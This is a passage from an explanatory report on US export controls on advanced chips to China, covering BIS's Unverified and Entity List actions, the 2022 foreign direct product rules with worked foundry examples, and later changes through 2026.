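Most of the 31 parties BIS added to the Unverified List had no obvious connection with AI chips. Five were universities or research institutes, including ShanghaiTech University and an institute for mineral resources. At least six had names that suggest optics or lasers, and four had names that suggest testing or measurement. Others included Guangxi Yuchai Machinery, an engine maker, and the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, which makes vaccines. Names are a rough guide to what a company does, but none of the 31 was a well-known designer of AI chips. The parties most closely related to the chip controls were Yangtze Memory, China's main producer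 of NAND flash, and Beijing Naura Magnetoelectric, part of a group that makes chipmaking equipment.

### Sixty days, then another sixty

More importantly, BIS amended the Entity List criteria in § 744.11 so that a government's obstruction of checks could get a company listed for "circumstances that may be outside of its own control". A company that wanted a visit could therefore face a license requirement because officials in Beijing had not arranged one.

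A memorandum issued the same day by BIS's head of export enforcement set a timetable. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS would start the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a check had not taken place within 60 days of the request. If the company's government was still preventing the check after another 60 days, BIS would start the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period ran from October 7 to December 6.

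That process was not automatic, because a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides on the Entity List. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Akin Gump also pointed out that BIS had not explained which of the 31 parties it had put on the Unverified List because of government obstruction, so a listed company could not tell whether the waiting period before a possible move to the Entity List had begun.

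### What happened to the listed companies

China began to allow more checks within weeks. In early December, BIS undersecretary Alan Estevez reported a "change in attitude" at China's Ministry of Commerce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). On December 16, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). Eleven of them, including ShanghaiTech and Guangxi Yuchai, had been among the 31 added in October.

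Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said in BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) that the new policy was "yielding results". The timing supports this, since the 26 parties were removed ten days after the first deadline, and 15 of them had been on the list since before October. But China had allowed some checks before then. BIS had verified nine other Chinese parties by the day it announced the policy, and according to Akin Gump, seven of those had been on the list only since February 2022.

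BIS instead carried out its threat on nine Russian parties, which it moved to the Entity List in the December rule because their government had prevented checks for 60 days or more. The United States lost little by doing this, because it had already restricted most trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

In August 2023, BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties from the list, including 11 from the October 2022 group. According to BIS's *Published 2023* (2023), the agency removed four parties that December and added 13 from China a few days later.

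In December 2022, BIS moved two Chinese companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List. One of them, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, makes lithography machines for printing circuits onto silicon. It had passed its check, but BIS put it on the Entity List for acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernization. A successful check confirms that a company is a legitimate recipient of particular goods, but does not protect it from other controls.

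BIS moved Yangtze Memory from the Unverified List to the Entity List, citing a risk that the company would divert goods to others on the Entity List, including the telecommunications company Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. The move came just after the 60-day policy's deadline, but BIS wrote in the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) that the decision was unrelated to a blocked check.

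Yangtze Memory had announced 128-layer flash memory in 2020, so the chip-factory control had restricted supplies for its advanced production since October 7. The new listing went further and required a license for everything subject to the EAR, whatever its intended use.

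## How the rule reached chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs the A100 in California, but the contract chipmaker TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. A finished chip can go from there to a server factory elsewhere in Asia and then to a buyer in Shanghai without entering the United States. A control only on exports from US soil would not have covered that sale. The EAR's rule on US content probably would not have covered it either, because that rule is based on the American parts inside a product, not the American software and machines used to make it.

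BIS extended its controls to foreign-made chips through three foreign direct product (FDP) rules, which took effect on October 21, 2022. An FDP rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because it was made with specified US technology, software or equipment. BIS wrote new FDP rules for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and extended an existing one to 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List. BIS explained that foreign factories make many supercomputer parts with US technology, so more conventional controls would do little to keep those parts from the listed organizations.

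### What counts as a direct product

All three rules have the same basic test for production. An item can meet it in either of two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of listed technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using it. If an engineer lays out a chip with American design software, the design is a direct product of that software.
- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. One "major component" of the plant is enough, and the EAR defines this as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A Taiwanese chip can therefore qualify because of a single etching machine.

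The lists contain about 18 codes for software and technology in electronics, computers and telecommunications. Some, such as 3D991 and 3E991, cover fairly ordinary software and technology that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) otherwise controls mainly for anti-terrorism reasons, so the test is easy to meet. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that exceeding the 2022 chip thresholds was "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools.

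Whether most advanced chips were subject to the EAR depended on what each rule required besides US technology. All three rules required "knowledge" about where the item was going or who was involved, so the same Taiwanese chip could be subject to the EAR in one sale but not in another.

### Advanced chips bound for China

The advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h), covered chips and computers that met the parameters of 3A090 or 4A090, including those with encryption functions that BIS classified elsewhere. It also covered the technology for developing or producing them. The rule applied only if the seller knew that the item was going to China, or that someone would build it into a part, component, computer or other equipment going there.

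BIS made an exception for finished equipment designated EAR99, which means it is subject to the EAR but not listed on the Commerce Control List. If a foreign manufacturer built a controlled chip into an EAR99 laboratory instrument for a Chinese hospital, this part of the rule apparently did not apply.

A commenter argued that BIS did not need the new rule because it duplicated an older FDP rule for national security items. BIS replied that the two rules overlapped but that the new one covered some additional items.

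### Anything for a Chinese supercomputer

The supercomputer rule, § 734.9(i), had no performance threshold. Any foreign-made item that met the production test became subject to the EAR if the seller knew it was for designing, building, running or repairing a supercomputer in or bound for China. The same applied if the item would go into a component for such a supercomputer or be used to make that component.

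An item that was subject to the EAR did not necessarily need a license. The supercomputer FDP rule relied on § 744.23 for the license requirement, and that section listed particular codes for chips, computers and components. BIS wrote that the two provisions "generally match" and that items meeting the FDP rule should also need a license under § 744.23, but the FDP rule was broader. For example, a foreign-made network switch in ECCN 5A991 was subject to the EAR if its manufacturer used listed US technology and knew that the switch was for a Chinese supercomputer. But § 744.23 did not list 5A991, so that section did not require a license for the switch.

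BIS confirmed that once a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, the seller must also consider the regulations' other license requirements. So the switch still needed a license if the supercomputer's owner was on the Entity List with an entry covering all items subject to the EAR. BIS could also require one by notifying the seller directly.

### Footnote 4

The third rule, § 734.9(e)(2), applied to organizations that BIS marked with a "footnote 4" on the Entity List. BIS already had a similar rule for organizations marked with footnote 1, which was created for Huawei and its affiliates. The footnote 4 rule covered two more codes than the footnote 1 rule, for encryption software and technology.

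BIS gave the new mark to 28 Chinese organizations that it had put on the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They included:

- seven national supercomputing centers
- four universities, among them the National University of Defense Technology
- six companies known for surveillance or AI software, such as SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Dahua
- 11 other organizations, mostly chip designers and computer makers, such as Phytium, Sugon and Sunway Microelectronics

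These organizations already needed a license for everything subject to the EAR. The footnote changed which foreign-made items were subject to the EAR. It applied regardless of an item's performance or destination, so a basic chip delivered to a listed company's office in Malaysia was covered if it met the production test.

In her briefing, Kendler said the rule required a license for exports from abroad to any of the 28 listed organizations. The regulation also covered items for use in anything that one of them produced, purchased or ordered. For example, a South Korean company would need a license to sell memory chips to an unlisted assembler in Vietnam if it knew that the assembler would put them into servers that Sugon had ordered.

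BIS later interpreted the rule even more broadly. A commenter asked about an unlisted company that buys a footnote 4 organization's product, adds a foreign-made part and sells the result to someone else. BIS answered that the part needs a license because adding it is part of the listed organization's "larger" production process. This reading is strained, because a manufacturer has normally finished producing something before selling it. BIS said the answer would depend on the facts if a listed organization only owned shares in one of the companies involved, and it invited companies to ask.

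| | Advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h) | Supercomputer rule, § 734.9(i) | Footnote 4 rule, § 734.9(e)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made items covered | Chips and computers at 3A090 or 4A090 performance, and their technology | Any that meet the production test | Any that meet the production test |
| What the seller must know | The item, or equipment containing it, is going to China | The item is for a supercomputer in or bound for China | A listed organization is a party to the deal, or the item is for something it makes, buys or orders |
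| License requirement | § 742.6(a)(6) | § 744.23, for listed codes only | § 744.11(a)(2)(ii) |

One provision of the advanced computing rule, not shown in the table, applied to chip designs from Chinese companies even if the finished chips were not going to China.

### A Chinese chip from a Taiwanese foundry

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI accelerator and orders it from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, in Taiwan. The company is not on the Entity List. Its chip can perform 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and exchange data with other chips at 640 gigabytes per second. The foundry would work through the advanced computing rule like this:

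1. The chip's TOPS-bit value is 8000, and both this and its transfer rate exceed the thresholds, so it has 3A090 performance.
2. The foundry uses machines that are direct products of listed US technology, so the chip meets the production test.
3. The foundry knows that the customer wants the chips delivered to Shanghai.

The chips are therefore subject to the EAR, and the foundry needs a BIS license to ship them. BIS reviews applications for that license with a presumption of denial. The foundry would still need the license if it first sent the chips to Malaysia for packaging, knowing that they would go on to China. The temporary general license would not apply, because it covered only chips for customers outside China.

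If the designer cut the transfer rate to 500 gigabytes per second, the advanced computing rule would no longer apply. The foundry would still need a license if it knew the chips were for a Chinese supercomputer, since they would fall under 3A991, one of the codes in § 744.23. If BIS put the designer on the Entity List with a footnote 4 designation, the foundry would need a license for any chip it made for the company.

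### A US license to send a design out of China

Suppose the Shanghai company keeps its fast chip but sells it only to customers in Germany. The finished chips are not going to China, so the 2022 rule does not require the foundry to get a license to ship them. But the company first has to send its design to Taiwan, and BIS controlled that step too.

The advanced computing rule covered technology that a company headquartered in China had developed for producing a chip or a mask, the patterned plate that a factory uses to print circuits. Under § 742.6(a)(6), anyone sending such technology from China to any other country needed a BIS license if it was the direct product of software subject to the EAR and was for chips or computers that met the performance thresholds in 3A090 or 4A090. A Chinese company that used American software to design such a chip therefore needed a US license to send the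 design abroad.

BIS justified this by citing earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese organizations had ended up supporting China's military modernization. BIS had little direct power over a designer in Shanghai, but much more over a foundry that depended on American machines. It advised companies outside China to confirm that the sender of the technology had a license. If the sender didn't have one, the EAR's General Prohibition 10 barred anyone from doing anything further with the technology, which would include using it to make chips.

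The Chinese company could avoid this requirement by designing the chip with software that was not subject to the EAR. It could then have chips made for German customers, but chips for China would still fall under the rule because of the machines the foundry used.

### The model certificate

A company in the middle of a supply chain may not know how its suppliers made a chip. BIS therefore published a model certificate in which a supplier states that it has reviewed the advanced computing rule and that, to its knowledge, the item would be subject to the EAR if it went to China. The supplier also promises to comply with the regulations. Several companies, such as affiliates that work on the same product, can sign one certificate together.

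A supplier uses the certificate to warn a company, such as a chip packager in Malaysia, that a chip meets the production and performance conditions. The certificate does not clear the chip for shipment, so the packager still has to find out where it is going. The certificate is only as reliable as the supplier's information. BIS did not require companies to use it and did not consider it sufficient due diligence by itself. A company that could not obtain one had to investigate the item itself and might need BIS authorization before passing it on. Kendler also told exporters that they still had to know their customers even with a certificate.

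### Objections, and how BIS answered them

Commenters questioned whether BIS had the legal authority to change the FDP rules this way. BIS answered in one sentence that the changes were consistent with the Export Control Reform Act, without explaining why. Commenters also raised a practical objection, that foreign manufacturers would replace American software and equipment so that BIS could no longer control their products. One commenter asked BIS to exclude EAR99 items and those controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS refused, saying that many low-level items are useful at any level of technology, but said it would watch for signs that companies were designing out US content.

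Another commenter wanted BIS to let US companies supply civilian customers if allies did not adopt similar controls and foreign substitutes were readily available. BIS promised only to keep reviewing the rules. The commenter had a point, since a control that depends on American technology weakens as foreign companies learn to do without it. But this takes time, and BIS was relying on how hard it was to make the most advanced chips without American technology.

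BIS was more willing to concede that the rules were a burden. A foreign manufacturer had to know what technology was behind its product, how fast the product was, where it would end up and whether a footnote 4 organization was involved. One commenter expected many companies to break the rules through misunderstanding. BIS replied that each rule is a series of questions, and that a single "no" often means the rule does not apply. That is a fair answer for a company that sells finished servers to a known customer in France, but it is less reassuring for one that sells cheap components to distributors, because the supercomputer and footnote 4 rules have no performance threshold that would exclude those components.

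The knowledge requirement partly protects such a company, but it also makes the rules easier to evade. In comments on the supercomputer control in § 744.23, one company noted that a Chinese customer could quietly upgrade an ordinary computer past the threshold after the sale. It suggested that BIS publish a list of known supercomputers. BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputer organizations to the Entity List. It said it expected sellers to evaluate information that reached them in the normal course of business, but not to collect a statement from every computer user in China.

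### Cambricon and other additions

On December 16, 2022, BIS added 21 more Chinese organizations to the Entity List with a footnote 4 designation, according to the Federal Register. Ten were companies in the group of Cambricon, which designs AI chips. The others included the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and several companies and institutes connected with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense electronics company.

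BIS's stated reason was that the 21 organizations had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernization. It described them as a group, calling them major AI chip organizations that were, or had close ties to, government organizations supporting the Chinese military. It did not say what Cambricon itself had done.

For Cambricon, the listing mattered more than the chip thresholds. The company has no factory of its own, and under the advanced computing rule a foreign foundry could still have made chips for it that were below 4800 TOPS-bit or had slower links. From December 16, a foundry using listed US technology needed a license for those chips too, and BIS would presume denial. In October 2023, BIS added another 13 Chinese organizations involved in developing advanced chips, again with footnote 4.

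### How BIS changed the rules for foundries

The October 2023 rule also extended the advanced computing FDP rule to items bound for many other countries that BIS associated with a risk of diversion. The FDP rule now covered items for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the items were sent. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers abroad. So if the Shanghai company's German customer was its own subsidiary, the foundry now needed a license. BIS also adapted the model certificate to cover every FDP rule, and allowed customers to give one to their suppliers as well as receive one from them.

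BIS told foundries to treat a chip as probably controlled, unless they could establish otherwise, if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory and the customer ordering it was connected with one of the covered countries.

By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, and a customer could order a chip just under that number and have another company package it into a faster product. Foundries also had trouble checking what customers told them. Some contracts barred them from analyzing the design file, and a chip's performance could be hard to work out even with the file. BIS therefore based the presumption it introduced that month on facts that were easier to verify, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

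### New FDP rules, and a detour through the United States

None of the three 2022 rules covered foreign-made chipmaking equipment as such. The preamble from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the advanced computing rule as including items for use with chipmaking equipment in China, but the regulatory text did not include them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) created further foreign direct product rules aimed at China's ability to produce advanced chips.

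A month later, the AI Diffusion Rule applied the same idea to AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it included an FDP rule for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that developers abroad produced on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. The controls initially applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025, BIS decided not to enforce any part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

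This decision created uncertainty, which BIS resolved in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The place of manufacture also affects sales under the January 2026 policy, because BIS limited case-by-case review to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. On January 14, the day before the new policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips that do not help build up the US technology supply chain, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The duty would probably apply to an H200 that enters the country only for testing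 and shipment to China.
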